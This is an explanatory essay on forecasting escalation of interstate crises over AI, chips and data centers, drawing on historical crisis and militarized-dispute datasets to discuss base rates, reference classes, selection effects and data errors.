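# What past interstate crises imply for forecasting escalation over AI

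## Crises, escalation and base rates: the basic concepts

Forecasting escalation means estimating how likely a confrontation between states is to turn violent, or more violent than it already is. Political scientists have kept systematic records of such confrontations for decades, and forecasters can use these records to estimate the probability that a new one will escalate. States have lately begun to quarrel over AI as well, including the capabilities of a rival's AI systems, the data centers that run them, and the specialized chips inside. A forecaster might ask, for example, how likely the states involved are to end up fighting after a government cuts off a rival's supply of chips, or after a drone hits a data center on foreign soil.

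Prediction markets such as Polymarket and Kalshi now put prices on questions such as whether one state will strike another by a given date. If a contract pays a dollar when the strike happens, a price of 30 cents amounts to a 30 percent chance. Rao (2026), in *Revenge of the Experts*, argues that having money at stake does little to improve a forecast that starts from a bad base rate.

### Base rates and reference classes

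A base rate is the frequency of an outcome in a defined set of past cases, called the reference class. It does not take into account the details of the new case. If the reference class is crises since 1945, for example, the base rate of war is the share of those crises that led to war.

The most obvious base rate for war is the yearly chance that any two states fight. Most pairs of states, such as Indonesia and Bolivia, have no dispute at all, so Rao calls this rate "almost useless".

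Some invented numbers show how misleading this starting point is. A world of 195 states has 18,915 pairs of states. If ten pairs fight in a given year, a pair picked at random has about a 0.05 percent chance of fighting. If 40 pairs are in a crisis that year, and eight of the ten fights break out among them, a pair in crisis has a 20 percent chance. A forecaster who began at 0.05 percent could reach 20 percent by treating the crisis as evidence, but the odds would have to rise by a factor of about 470, and few people adjust that far by feel. It is safer to begin with the pairs in crisis. Most published statistical models of conflict, Rao notes, cover every pair of states, so a forecaster who borrows a probability from one of them may also start too low. Forecasters can also make the opposite mistake, the base-rate fallacy, by reasoning from troop movements and ultimatums alone without asking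 how often these led to fighting in the past.

Even after identifying a crisis, a forecaster has to choose a reference class for it. The class of all crises since 1918 is large, but it mixes border wars between neighbours with standoffs between nuclear powers. Crises between nuclear-armed states over a technology would be much more similar to a Chinese-American dispute over chips, but there are so few of them that adding or removing one case would greatly change the estimated frequency of escalation. No rule determines the correct class, but a forecaster can use several and see how much the estimate changes.

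### What counts as a crisis

Much of this work relies on the International Crisis Behavior (ICB) Project's dataset of crises since 1918. *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918-2001* (Brecher and Wilkenfeld, 2003) defines a crisis by three perceptions among a state's highest-level decision-makers: a threat to basic values, finite time in which to respond, and a high probability of military hostilities. These basic values range from economic interests and influence abroad to territory, the survival of a regime and the existence of the state.

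All three conditions concern what leaders believed. The coders date the start of a crisis by searching diaries, memoirs and speeches for the event that leaders took as the onset of danger. A case still qualifies if the leaders thought war was close, even if an analyst later concludes that it never was.

A state has a "foreign policy crisis" when its leaders hold these three beliefs, and an international crisis is made up of such linked foreign policy crises. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States, the Soviet Union and Cuba each had a foreign policy crisis, and the ICB groups them as one case. The case opens when the first leadership perceives a crisis and closes when the last one stops perceiving it. A base rate drawn from these data is therefore a frequency per crisis, not per unit of time, whereas a market contract nearly always has an expiry date. A crisis that turns into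 war in its fourteenth month counts as a war in the records but as a "no" on a twelve-month contract that began with the crisis.

Many disputes fall just short of being crises. In *Near crises in world politics*, Iakhnis and James (2019) collected cases in which leaders perceived a threat and finite time to respond, but no heightened probability of hostilities. They call these near crises. Of the three conditions, only the expectation of hostilities can be absent on its own, they explain, because leaders who expect hostilities must already believe that they are threatened and that time is short. In one case, from 1950, Bulgaria gave its Turkish population three months to leave, and the Turkish government faced a refugee emergency with a deadline but no prospect of war. Another is the Toshiba propeller incident of 1986–88, in which a Toshiba subsidiary had sold the Soviet Union machine tools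 that helped it make quieter submarine propellers. This case may be the most instructive for disputes over chips, because the technology had plain military value and the sale enraged Washington, yet the dispute did not become a crisis.

A militarized dispute, or confrontation, is instead defined by what states did. The Correlates of War Project's *Militarized Interstate Disputes (v5.0)* covers cases where one state threatened, displayed or used military force against another. Gibler and Miller (2023), in *The Militarized Interstate Confrontation (MIC) Codebook*, re-coded the same kind of case after finding many errors in the older data, and prefer the word "confrontation". Their list of militarized actions includes threats, alerts, mobilizations, blockades, seizures and attacks.

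| | Leaders perceive a threat to basic values | Leaders perceive finite time to respond | Leaders see hostilities as probable | A state threatens, displays or uses force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near crisis | Required | Required | Absent | Not required |
| Interstate crisis | Required | Required | Required | Not required |
| Militarized dispute | Not required | Not required | Not required | Required |

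Crises and militarized disputes do not always coincide. In 1960 Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane, which was clearly a use of force, yet Iakhnis and James classify the episode as a near crisis. Brecher and Wilkenfeld list embargoes among the economic acts that can trigger (start) a crisis, but embargoes are not among Gibler and Miller's militarized actions. A ban on chip exports could thus set off an interstate crisis without being a militarized dispute.

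This has a practical consequence. The ICB data contain only disputes that leaders already thought might end in fighting, and Iakhnis and James warn that conclusions about escalation may be biased when every case in the sample has already escalated a good way. That bias is a selection effect: the factors under study have filtered the cases before anyone counts them. A forecaster who applies the crisis base rate to an ordinary trade quarrel will overstate the danger. The remedy is to split the estimate:

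chance of serious fighting ≈ chance that the dispute becomes a crisis × chance that such a crisis escalates

If one in ten disputes of a given kind became a crisis, and three in ten of those crises escalated (invented numbers again), the chance of escalation at the outset would be 3 percent. It would rise to 30 percent on the day the leaders began to expect hostilities. The formula leaves out fighting that starts without a prior crisis, but this makes little difference because a surprise attack would itself normally put its victim in a crisis.

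### Four levels of violence

Brecher and Wilkenfeld sort each crisis by the violence that occurred in it. There are four levels, and the codebook fixes each by example, without a death toll:

- No violence, as in the Cienfuegos crisis of 1970, when the United States objected to a Soviet submarine base in Cuba.
- Minor clashes, as on the Amur River in 1937, between Soviet and Japanese forces.
- Serious clashes, as in the first Taiwan Strait crisis of 1954–55, when China attacked islands that the government in Taiwan held.
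- Full-scale war, as between India and Pakistan over Bangladesh in 1971.

Escalation generally means a move to a higher level of violence. In counts from the ICB data, it means more narrowly that a crisis reached serious clashes or full-scale war.

The two senses do not always agree, because the ICB level describes the crisis as a whole and a crisis can be violent from its first hour. Brecher and Wilkenfeld code the timing of violence separately. The 1929 crisis over the Chinese Eastern Railway escalated in the ordinary sense, because it began on 13 July and Soviet and Chinese troops did not fight until 12 August. The Bay of Pigs crisis of 1961 began with the bombing of Cuban targets. A crisis that opened with a large battle and went no further would still count as one that reached serious clashes. If a dispute begins with a drone strike on a data center, the forecaster therefore has to decide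 whether the question is about any fighting, which has already happened, or about fighting beyond the initial strike.

Gibler and Miller use another scale for confrontations, with five numbered hostility levels: no militarized action, threat, display of force, use of force, and war. They warn users against treating the levels as ordered. A blockade counts as use of force, so it gets a higher number than a nuclear alert, which counts as display of force, but few governments would consider the nuclear alert milder. The popular image of an escalation ladder, on which conflicts rise through ordered steps, depends on such an ordering.

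### Three kinds of AI-related crisis

An AI-related crisis is an interstate crisis whose trigger, target or main stake is AI capabilities, data centers or chips. These kinds of crisis are rather different, and past cases that resemble one may have little relevance to another.

A crisis over a rival's AI capabilities would grow out of fear of what the rival will soon be able to do. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect states to react to a bid for superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks) as they would to a threat to their survival. They propose a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), in which rivals deter such bids by threatening to disable the AI projects behind them. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) restate the premise that no superpower would stay passive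 while a rival turned an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage.

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) considers it quite unclear whether AI could ever give one state lasting dominance over the rest, but points out that a rival government might be tempted to strike early if it believed that AI could. Its leaders would have to believe that such dominance is possible, that the United States is on track to get it, and that the United States would use it to destroy their country's independence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) gives further reasons to doubt that a state would strike. Policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and it is hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear-armed rival over activity that looks harmless. Yet the paper allows that either might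 accept the risk of nuclear war, as the United States did in the Cuban missile crisis, if the other side's AI were visibly improving itself at great speed.

In ICB terms, much of this disagreement is about whether leaders would perceive a threat and a deadline. A slow race has no obvious date by which anyone must act, so it could go on for years without becoming a crisis. But Brecher and Wilkenfeld count intelligence reports and changes in a rival's offensive capability among the possible triggers, so news of a sudden breakthrough in a foreign laboratory could start a crisis before any troops moved.

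A crisis over a data center has a physical target, which matters to states because banks, payment systems, government services, some military work and the training of AI systems all depend on the computers inside. Data centers are also easy to hit. Connor Martin, in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine's Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk*, describes them as big, immobile and expensive to rebuild. Drones struck data centers in two wars in 2026. After Iranian drones hit Amazon sites in the Gulf in March, Iran's Fars News Agency said the one in Bahrain was targeted for its possible role in enemy military and intelligence work, according to Fortune's *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (2026). Ukraine's strikes on Russian data centers in October appeared to be aimed at Russia's AI ambitions, Reuters reported in KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's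 top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, and sanctions make the chips inside hard to replace.

Strikes like these are hard to classify because they came during wars. Since hostilities are already under way in a war, the ICB includes an event only if leaders perceived an adverse change in the military balance and the event marked a turning point. A wartime raid on a data center would often fail that test, though the same raid in peacetime would almost certainly start a new crisis. A host government could also seize a foreign-owned data center without violence, which would resemble the nationalizations of property that Brecher and Wilkenfeld list among economic triggers.

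A crisis over chips would concern who may buy them or who controls the places that make them. Advanced chips matter to states because leading AI systems need many of them and one company, the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC), makes almost all, as the Taipei Times (2026) reported from Stanford University's annual AI Index. The Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* puts Taiwan's share of the most advanced logic chips, the kind that AI requires, at about 90 percent. China claims Taiwan as its territory, and Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would make a crisis in the Taiwan Strait more likely to escalate to war.

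Such a crisis might not be AI-related, however. If China blockaded the island over a declaration of independence, the main stake would be sovereignty, even though chip supplies everywhere would be at risk. Chips would be the stake if China imposed the blockade to keep them from American AI companies. Governments seldom have a single motive, so a forecaster who wants a usable question has to decide beforehand which cases would count.

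## How often past crises escalated

Version 16 of the International Crisis Behavior (ICB) Project's data, the latest release, covers 512 international crises from 1918 to 2021. The project also counts 1,131 crisis actors, meaning states whose leaders perceived a crisis, and 1,000 crisis dyads. A pair of states is a crisis dyad if at least one was in crisis and at least one had directed a hostile action against the other. Each crisis therefore has about two actors and two dyads on average.

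The choice between these units can change a base rate substantially. Suppose ten crises involve two states each, an eleventh involves ten states, and only the eleventh becomes a war. Then one of the 11 crises led to war (9 percent), but ten of the 30 states went to war (33 percent). A forecaster needs the 9 percent figure to estimate whether a crisis will lead to war, and the 33 percent figure to estimate whether a particular state in a crisis will end up at war. The rates below are all per crisis.

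### Outcomes since 1945

Rao found that about a quarter of the crises after 1945 passed without violence and about a third stopped at minor clashes. Another quarter peaked at serious clashes, and the remaining 17 percent became full-scale wars. The last two groups, about 42 percent of the crises, escalated in the ICB sense.

The levels measure the amount of fighting, not the importance of the crisis. Brecher and Wilkenfeld's example of minor clashes is the Prague Spring crisis of 1968, in which Warsaw Pact troops occupied Czechoslovakia against little armed resistance. An unopposed seizure of a chip factory could likewise be grouped with border skirmishes. A forecaster who counts such a seizure as escalation needs a broader definition than the one behind the 42 percent figure, and therefore a higher base rate.

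### The opening act

Rao found that crises that began with a violent act, direct or indirect, escalated to serious clashes or war about 61 percent of the time. The share was about 19 percent after a non-violent military move, such as a mobilization or a show of force, and about 23 percent after a verbal, political or economic act.

The 61 percent figure is partly a result of the definitions, because a crisis that opens with a large-scale attack counts as escalated from the start. It therefore probably overstates the chance that a violent opening leads to something worse. The rates for non-violent openings do not have this problem, so they better measure escalation in the ordinary sense.

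A crisis that begins without violence can quickly turn into war. *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis* (Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of August 2008, when a Russian troop movement inside South Ossetia, a breakaway region of Georgia, triggered a crisis for the Georgian government. Georgia mobilized and declared war the next day.

The most useful number for disputes over chips would be the rate for economic triggers alone. The ICB codes these separately, but Rao combines them with verbal and political triggers. One case in Beardsley and colleagues resembles a supply cutoff. In September 1992 Russia set off a crisis by announcing that it was suspending arms shipments to Georgia. Georgia, though much weaker, used force later that year by seizing a Russian arms depot, but its troops were already fighting Russian-backed separatists.

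Even a proper count of crises with economic triggers might leave their escalation rate uncertain. In a hypothetical example, if three of 15 such crises had escalated, the observed rate would be 20 percent, but the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 45 percent.

Rao's three groups also leave out several kinds of trigger in the ICB codebook. One is "external change", which would probably cover news of a breakthrough in a foreign AI laboratory, so none of the three rates strictly applies to a crisis that began with such news.

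Rao also doesn't give a separate rate for crises between major powers. The ICB codes the involvement of great powers (through 1945) and superpowers (after that), so anyone with the data could calculate one, but the number of cases would again be small. Most crises in the data don't involve rivalry between major powers. Using 42 percent for a confrontation between the United States and China means assuming that crises between nuclear-armed rivals escalate as often as crises in general.

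### The stakes

According to Rao, crises in which leaders saw a threat to their state's existence escalated about 69 percent of the time, compared with about 37 percent for other crises. The ICB classifies each crisis by the gravest threat that any participant perceived. Its categories rise from economic threats and limited military damage, through threats to territory and influence, to grave damage and finally threats to existence. The 37 percent figure covers every category below threats to existence, so it is probably too high for a dispute in which both sides see only money at stake.

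The 69 percent rate is hard to interpret because fighting can also cause a government to perceive a threat to its existence. Brecher and Wilkenfeld's example of such a threat is Ethiopia in 1934–36, where the threat came from the Italian invasion. A government that considers a rival's AI project a threat to its survival before any fighting is in a rather different position from one with foreign troops on its soil, and the rate combines both situations.

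### How precise the rates are

Rao publishes percentages without the counts behind them, but other sources allow a rough estimate. Beardsley and colleagues count 300 crises between 1963 and 2019, so the total since 1945 must be higher, and 300 is a cautious figure to use.

Rao's rates imply that about half of all crises began violently, since 61 percent of those crises escalated, about 21 percent of the others did, and the overall rate was 42 percent. This is close to the count by Iakhnis and James, who found violent triggers in 220 of 470 crises from 1918 to 2015, or 47 percent. By the same reasoning, about 15 percent of all crises were existential.

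The table below uses these sizes and gives a 95 percent interval for each rate, which is the range of underlying rates that are plausible given chance variation. The figures for the two non-violent triggers are based on an assumed even split of the remaining 150 crises.

| Crises since 1945 | Outcome | Rate | Assumed number of crises | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | Full-scale war | 17% | 300 | 13–22% |
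| All | Serious clashes or war | 42% | 300 | 37–48% |
| Violent trigger | Serious clashes or war | 61% | 150 | 53–68% |
| Non-violent military trigger | Serious clashes or war | 19% | 75 | 12–29% |
| Verbal, political or economic trigger | Serious clashes or war | 23% | 75 | 15–34% |
| Threat to existence | Serious clashes or war | 69% | 45 | 54–81% |
| Lesser threat | Serious clashes or war | 37% | 255 | 31–43% |

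The gaps between violent and non-violent triggers and between existential and lesser threats are much too large to be chance. The gap between 19 and 23 percent would be within chance even in a sample of 500 crises, so a forecaster has no reason to consider either a mobilization or an embargo safer than the other.

These intervals are too narrow because the calculation treats every crisis as independent. Iakhnis and James report that 58 percent of crises arose within a protracted conflict, so the same adversaries recur. Ten crises between India and Pakistan provide less information than ten crises between ten different pairs of states.

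In Iakhnis and James's data, 372 of 470 crises stopped short of full-scale war. The other 98, or 21 percent, reached it, with an interval of 17 to 25 percent. Those 98 crises represent fewer than 98 wars, because the ICB counts several crises within the Korean War of 1950–53 and several within the Second World War. Since the 21 percent rate includes crises that occurred during existing wars, it is somewhat too high as an estimate of how often a new crisis starts a new war.

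### Changing the denominator

All of these rates cover only disputes in which leaders had started to expect hostilities. Iakhnis and James also identified near crises, in which there was a threat and a deadline but leaders did not expect hostilities. They found 86 of these between 1918 and 2015 that never became crises. Adding them to the 470 crises lowers the rate of war from 21 to 18 percent (98 out of 556).

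The real drop in the rate of war is probably larger. Iakhnis and James warn that they likely missed some near crises, especially in Africa and the early decades, because disputes that fade away seldom make the news. If they found only one in five, the true number of near crises would be 430, and the rate of war would be 11 percent (98 of 900 crises and near crises).

About a dozen of the 86 near crises concerned trade, energy or fishing, including the American dispute with Spain over tungsten shipments in 1944, the Abadan dispute over Iranian oil in 1951–53, the United States embargo against Nicaragua in 1985, and a dispute between Brazil and Argentina over footwear. So the 23 percent figure for crises with verbal, political or economic triggers applies only to the minority of such disputes that became dangerous enough to enter the ICB data.

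Militarized disputes are much more common than crises. The Correlates of War Project lists approximately 300 disputes between 1993 and 2001, or about 33 a year. The ICB data include 22 crises from 1995 to 2001, or about three a year, which is roughly one crisis for every ten or eleven disputes. If serious fighting happens only in crises, and 42 percent of crises involve it, then about 4 percent of militarized disputes lead to serious fighting. For full-scale war, the figure would be between 1 and 2 percent.

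This calculation is rough because it applies a rate for the whole period after 1945 to seven fairly quiet years. Still, the base rate of war ranges from under 2 percent to about 20 percent, depending on whether the starting point is a dispute, a near crisis or a crisis. That range is far wider than any of the uncertainty in the table, so a forecaster's most important task is to determine which of these stages a confrontation has reached.

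### Errors in the dispute data

The dispute data are bigger than the crisis data and go back to 1816, but many of the cases are hardly disputes. In some, a government only protests, as when another state seizes one of its civilian fishing boats. The original coding rules count this as a militarized dispute. The University of Alabama's *Do Not Select on Fatal Conflicts!*, a commentary from the project that corrects these data, describes another common type, in which one state's troops chase rebels across a border. Often the neighbouring government is cooperating with the troops because it cannot police its own territory.

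Gibler and Miller (2024), in *The Militarized Interstate Confrontation Dataset, 1816-2014*, moved cases in which a state acted only against private citizens into a separate file. Their project also lists declarations of war separately. Many came from countries that declared war on one or more of the Axis powers to qualify for United Nations membership, without any threat, display or use of force. Because the hostility scale ranks a declaration of war as a use of force, each of these formalities looked like a serious confrontation.

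Other cases have no evidence behind them or duplicate one another. Steven Miller's *Gibler-Miller-Little (GML) MID Data* describes an earlier round of corrections, in which he and his colleagues recommended removing 373 disputes, almost 15 percent of the total. Some contained no militarized incident, some overlapped with other disputes, and for 19 the team could find no source. In total, they changed more than 72 percent of the data in some way.

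Many of the duplicates came from the Second World War. The original data listed a two-day dispute between Germany and Luxembourg in May 1940 separately from the war, and Gibler and Miller found that the clashes between Germany and Belgium appeared twice. They merged these and several similar cases into a single confrontation. Otherwise, each would have counted as a separate dispute that ended in war, even though all were part of the same one.

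Gibler and Miller estimate that the older data contain at least 2,588 errors about disputes and 5,913 about the states taking part. They have an interest in the result because they offer a replacement dataset, but they derived these numbers from the Correlates of War Project's own estimates. Before releasing version 3.10 in 2007, the Project looked into queries about nearly 150 disputes and corrected 74 of them. Gibler and Miller consider only the Project's data from 2002 onward reliable enough to check other results against.

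These corrections change base rates only modestly. Removing 15 percent of the cases raises any escalation rate by about a sixth, for example from 4 percent to 4.7 percent, if none of the removed cases had escalated. Gibler and Miller also found 108 new conflicts, which lowers the rate slightly if most of them were minor.

### Missing deaths and the Cuban missile crisis

The dispute data are full of trivial cases, so many researchers keep only disputes in which at least one soldier died, aiming to study those that had a real chance of becoming wars. The University of Alabama commentary explains why this goes wrong.

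The filter excludes some of the most dangerous confrontations of the twentieth century, including the Cuban missile crisis, for which the data list no military deaths, the Berlin blockade, and the Sudetenland crisis of 1938. Soviet forces did kill an American pilot, Rudolf Anderson, when they shot down his U-2 over Cuba on 27 October 1962, so a stricter count might restore that crisis, but the other two would still be missing. The filter keeps a 1965 clash in which two Turks died after a herd of sheep strayed toward Syrian forces, and a 1931 clash in which Bulgarian soldiers shot a Greek soldier who had crossed the border to tell them about some stray mules.

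Leaving out near misses biases the base rate of escalation upward, because these crises could have become wars but did not. A forecaster who studied only disputes with deaths would miss the nuclear crises that leaders settled without any.

Missing death counts create a second problem. More than 280 disputes in the original data, over 10 percent, have no figure for deaths, and most studies leave them out. When the Alabama project researched these cases, it found almost 40 with at least 100 deaths. Eleven had 1,000 or more, the usual threshold for a war, and four of those were already on the Correlates of War Project's separate list of wars. Studies that leave out disputes with unknown deaths therefore lose both peaceful near misses and actual wars, and it is hard to tell which loss distorts their results more.

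### Changes over time

Crises have not been equally frequent throughout the century. Version 4 of the ICB data goes up to 2001, Iakhnis and James give a total for 2015, and Version 16 goes up to 2021. Subtracting each total from the next shows about how many crises each period added.

| Period | Crises added | Crises per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1918–1994 | 412 | 5.4 |
| 1995–2001 | 22 | 3.1 |
| 2002–2015 | 42 | 3.0 |
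| 2016–2021 | 36 | 6.0 |

The last row is the least certain because the ICB team reviewed its older cases for Version 16, and some of the 36 crises could be older ones added in that review. Taken at face value, the numbers indicate that crises were less frequent for about two decades after the Cold War, then returned to their earlier frequency.

It is harder to tell whether crises became more or less likely to escalate. War followed in 21 percent of crises between 1918 and 2015 but only 17 percent of those after 1945, so the rate before 1945 must have been higher. If 300 of the 470 crises came after 1945, about 51 of them reached war. That leaves 47 wars among 170 earlier crises, or 28 percent, and the earlier rate would be higher still if there were fewer than 170 early crises. Much of the higher early rate probably reflects the Second World War. The ICB includes crises within that war,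 such as the Battle of Britain and Stalingrad, which began when full-scale war was already under way. The drop from 28 to 17 percent therefore does not prove that leaders learned to handle crises better.

Rao pools all years since 1945, so the rates do not show whether anything changed when the Cold War ended. Watts, Frederick and colleagues (2017), in *A More Peaceful World?*, a RAND Corporation study for the United States Army, found that armed conflicts had declined in number and intensity since then, with wars between states falling especially sharply. They expected this to last. They argued that a lasting reversal would require either a setback on the scale of the Great Depression to development, open economies, democracy and international institutions, or wars with new kinds of causes. They added, however, that the number of interstate wars had never fallen steadily.

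That forecast has not held up well so far. *Armed conflict and conflict management* (Davis and Pfeifer Cruz), a review by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), describes the return of large-scale conventional war between states in Europe as perhaps the most pronounced change since 2021, along with cross-border attacks by states in the Middle East. But wars between states are still a small part of all armed conflicts. *Armed conflicts active in 2023* (Davis), another SIPRI review, found active armed conflict in at least 52 states that year, but only three conflicts between states.

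Wars can become rarer because fewer crises begin or because fewer of them escalate, so a count of wars does not directly give the escalation rate. The table above suggests that a drop in the number of crises explains at least part of the decline in wars after the Cold War. The rarity of wars in the 2000s alone is therefore not a reason to lower the estimated chance that a crisis already in progress will escalate.

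The dispute data don't help much with this question either. For 2002 to 2010, the coders relied on news stories about how disputes began. Gibler and Miller found that the coders recorded victories a quarter as often as before, and states yielding a tenth as often. Comparing outcomes across periods would mostly measure this change of method.

The dispute and confrontation data end in 2014 and the ICB data in 2021, so none of these datasets covers Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 or the strikes on data centers in 2026. If crises have escalated more often since the data ended, the published base rates are too low.

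### How large wars become

A forecast of war also needs to estimate how big the war would be. The ICB levels don't include death tolls. Researchers who use the dispute data usually define a war as fighting with more than 1,000 military deaths, so a border war that killed 1,500 soldiers falls in the same category as the Second World War, which killed well over ten million.

With a range this wide, averages are misleading. If nine wars kill 5,000 soldiers each and a tenth kills ten million, the average is about a million, or 200 times the toll of each of the nine smaller wars. Expected deaths depend almost entirely on the chance of an enormous war, and that chance is the hardest number to estimate from a century of data because there have been so few such wars.

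The confrontation data include more than 270 cases with 1 to 25 military deaths. According to the University of Alabama commentary, the vast majority of these never came close to war. Deaths in such small numbers often result from accidents or misunderstandings, and they are weak evidence that a larger war is coming.

Until recently, researchers could hardly study how small clashes became large wars, because many death counts were missing and the war data did not fit together with the dispute data. Gibler and Miller's dataset gives a minimum and maximum number of deaths for every confrontation. *The Militarized Interstate Events (MIE) dataset, 1816–2014* (Gibler and Miller 2024) breaks confrontations down further into single events, with estimates of deaths for each pair of states. Researchers should now be able to calculate, for example, how often a confrontation that had killed 100 soldiers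 went on to kill 10,000.

A forecaster who starts from the 17 percent rate of full-scale war should estimate the chances of a limited war and a very large one separately, instead of attaching a typical death toll to that rate. The forecaster should also say that the base rates support only the sum of those two chances.

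## Which features went with escalation

The escalation rate varied greatly with the kind of trigger and with the gravity of the threat. Political scientists have tested many other features, mostly on militarized disputes rather than crises. A forecaster can start from the base rate and use their results to adjust the estimate.

The likelihood ratio is how many times as common a feature is among cases that escalated as among cases that did not. A forecaster multiplies the prior odds of escalation by this ratio to get the new odds. For example, if 60 percent of the disputes that became wars had some feature and 20 percent of the others did, the ratio is 3. A forecaster who started at 20 percent, or odds of 1 to 4, would then move to odds of 3 to 4, or about 43 percent.

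### Arms races

Some scholars argue that if two rivals both arm until neither can win easily, neither will attack. Others think such buildups deepen mistrust and strengthen the hawks on both sides. Four studies have used the same simple table to test whether arms races make war more likely. It counts how many disputes became wars with and without an arms race beforehand.

Wallace (1979), in *Arms Races and Escalation*, looked at 99 serious disputes between major powers. He fitted a smooth curve to each country's military spending to estimate how fast it was rising before the dispute, then multiplied the two countries' rates. He counted a high product as an arms race. War followed in 23 of the 28 disputes with an arms race and in 3 of the 71 without one.

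The result was unusually clean for social science, and critics soon found reasons to doubt it. Miller, who retells the debate, points out that Wallace never published the underlying measure and that others could not reproduce it. The index multiplied the two countries' rates of growth in military spending, so it could also be high when only one side was arming quickly. Growth of 10 percent a year in both countries gives a product of 100, but so does growth of 25 percent in one and 4 percent in the other. Finally, most of the support came from the two world wars, which Wallace had split into separate pairs of states. One of these pairs was the Soviet Union and Japan in 1945, years into the Second World War.

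Diehl (1983), in an article also called *Arms Races and Escalation*, recoded the disputes between major powers from 1816 to 1970 and counted only mutual buildups as arms races. War followed in 3 of 13 disputes with an arms race and in 9 of 73 without one. Diehl saw no real relationship, even after separating the centuries or allowing for one-sided buildups. But with only 3 wars in 13 arms-race disputes, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 8 to 50 percent, so Diehl could not have detected a moderate effect from these data.

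Sample (1997), in *Arms Races and Dispute Escalation*, tried to settle whether disputes with an arms race were more likely to become wars by combining the rival measures of arms races with the rival lists of disputes. The largest combination applied Diehl's index to 257 major-power disputes. Of the 53 disputes with an arms race, 14 became wars, compared with 17 of the 204 without. If arms races made no difference, about 6 of the 53 would be expected to become wars, and a gap this large would occur by chance about three times in 10,000. The association held for every measure and list, and removing the contested pairs from the world wars barely affected it.

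In 2025 Miller recalculated the table using the corrected confrontation data and included minor powers. The sample contained 2,324 confrontations between strategic rivals. A conflict between two rivals counted as a war if it caused at least 1,000 deaths. A confrontation counted as following an arms race if both sides had begun a buildup before it and had not stopped. Eritrea and Ethiopia, who went to war in 1998, had arguably been arming against each other since 1996. Miller cautions that this measure of buildups is unfinished.

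| Study | Cases | War after an arms race | War without one | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wallace | 99 major-power disputes | 23 of 28 (82%) | 3 of 71 (4%) | 12.9 |
| Diehl | 86 major-power disputes | 3 of 13 (23%) | 9 of 73 (12%) | 1.9 |
| Sample | 257 major-power disputes | 14 of 53 (26%) | 17 of 204 (8%) | 2.6 |
| Miller | 2,324 confrontations between rivals | 20 of 95 (21%) | 180 of 2,229 (8%) | 2.8 |

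The three later studies found fairly similar results. Between a fifth and a quarter of disputes that followed an arms race became wars, and the likelihood ratio is between 2 and 3. A forecaster who relied on Wallace in 1979 would have overstated the ratio by a factor of about five.

The absence of an arms race is much less informative. In Miller's data, 180 of the 200 wars happened without one, so learning that two rivals are not in an arms race lowers the estimated chance of war only from 8.6 to 8.1 percent.

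Miller's table also partly addresses the objection, raised by Crescenzi and Diehl (1998) in *Reconfiguring the Arms Race-War Debate*, that the link between arms races and war might be spurious. Hostile states tend both to arm and to fight, so arming could simply be a sign of hostility. All of Miller's pairs are rivals, and the gap is still there. But some rivalries are more bitter than others, and none of the four tables controls for that. Each of the 200 wars is also a pair of states at war, so a single large war can still appear several times.

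The dispute data are another source of doubt. *The Militarized Interstate Dispute Dataset*, a rejoinder by the team that maintains the original data, defends the team's finding that the proposed corrections made little difference to the core results of two published studies it replicated. Miller, Gibler and Little (2021) reply in *The Importance of Correct Measurement* that both replications contained substantial errors, and that fixing them changes the results considerably. For arms races, at least, Sample's older data and Miller's corrected data give nearly the same ratio.

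All of these measures concern conventional military power. Miller doubts that a modern arms race would show up in spending, troop numbers or ships, so a race in AI models and chips might not register in any of them.

### Territory and distance

Researchers do not agree on what counts as escalation. In the master's thesis *Restless Dyads*, Gökçe (2012) reran a set of published models with six definitions: the target responded with a militarized act, someone used force, both sides used force, someone died, more than 250 people died, or at least 1,000 died. An unanswered air strike that killed nobody would count as escalation under only the second.

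*Unpacking escalation* (Braithwaite and Lemke, 2011) modeled escalation under different definitions and found that the choice of definition matters a great deal. Few features had a robust relationship with escalation across the measures, but disputes over territory were consistently more likely to escalate. When a study links some other feature to a higher risk of escalation, a forecaster should check which definition it used before applying the result to a question that is worded differently.

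One possible explanation is that territory is hard to divide in a way that both sides will accept. Gökçe cites Paul Hensel, who found that states are more likely to respond in kind when land is at stake, and Paul Senese, who found that territorial disputes did not reach higher levels of hostility than other disputes, but that more people died in them once one side used force.

The direction of the effect is clearer than its size. Of the 137 disputes between 1993 and 2001 that opened with the use of force, Gökçe classifies about 31 percent as territorial, 25 percent as disputes over a government's policies, and 5 percent as attempts to change a regime. Territory was the most common issue, but calculating a likelihood ratio would also require the corresponding shares for disputes that did not involve force.

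Senese and Vasquez's *The Steps to War* (2008) estimated the effects of territorial claims and contiguity (sharing a border or lying close across water) together. Neighbours quarrel over land more than distant states do, so territory might matter only because neighbours can easily reach each other. According to a review by the political scientist Slantchev, the book found that territorial claims made war more likely, and more so between states that were not neighbours, while contiguity made militarized disputes more likely to begin but less likely to become wars.

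Disputes between neighbours are less dangerous on average, even though most wars are between neighbours, because so many of those disputes are minor incidents. If neighbours had ten times as many disputes as distant states, and each was half as likely to become a war, neighbours would still fight five times as many wars.

### Selection effects and regime type

The same problem affects the field's most famous claim, that democracies seldom fight each other. Whatever prevents some disputes from beginning also changes which kinds of disputes are left to escalate.

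An invented example shows how misleading this can be. Imagine 100 quarrels between pairs of democracies and 100 between other pairs, with 10 grave and 90 minor quarrels in each group. Whatever the regimes, a grave quarrel that becomes a crisis leads to war half the time, and a minor one a tenth of the time. The only difference is that democracies settle 80 of their 90 minor quarrels before a crisis begins, while the other pairs settle none.

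| | Pairs of democracies | Other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Quarrels | 100 | 100 |
| Grave quarrels that become crises | 10 | 10 |
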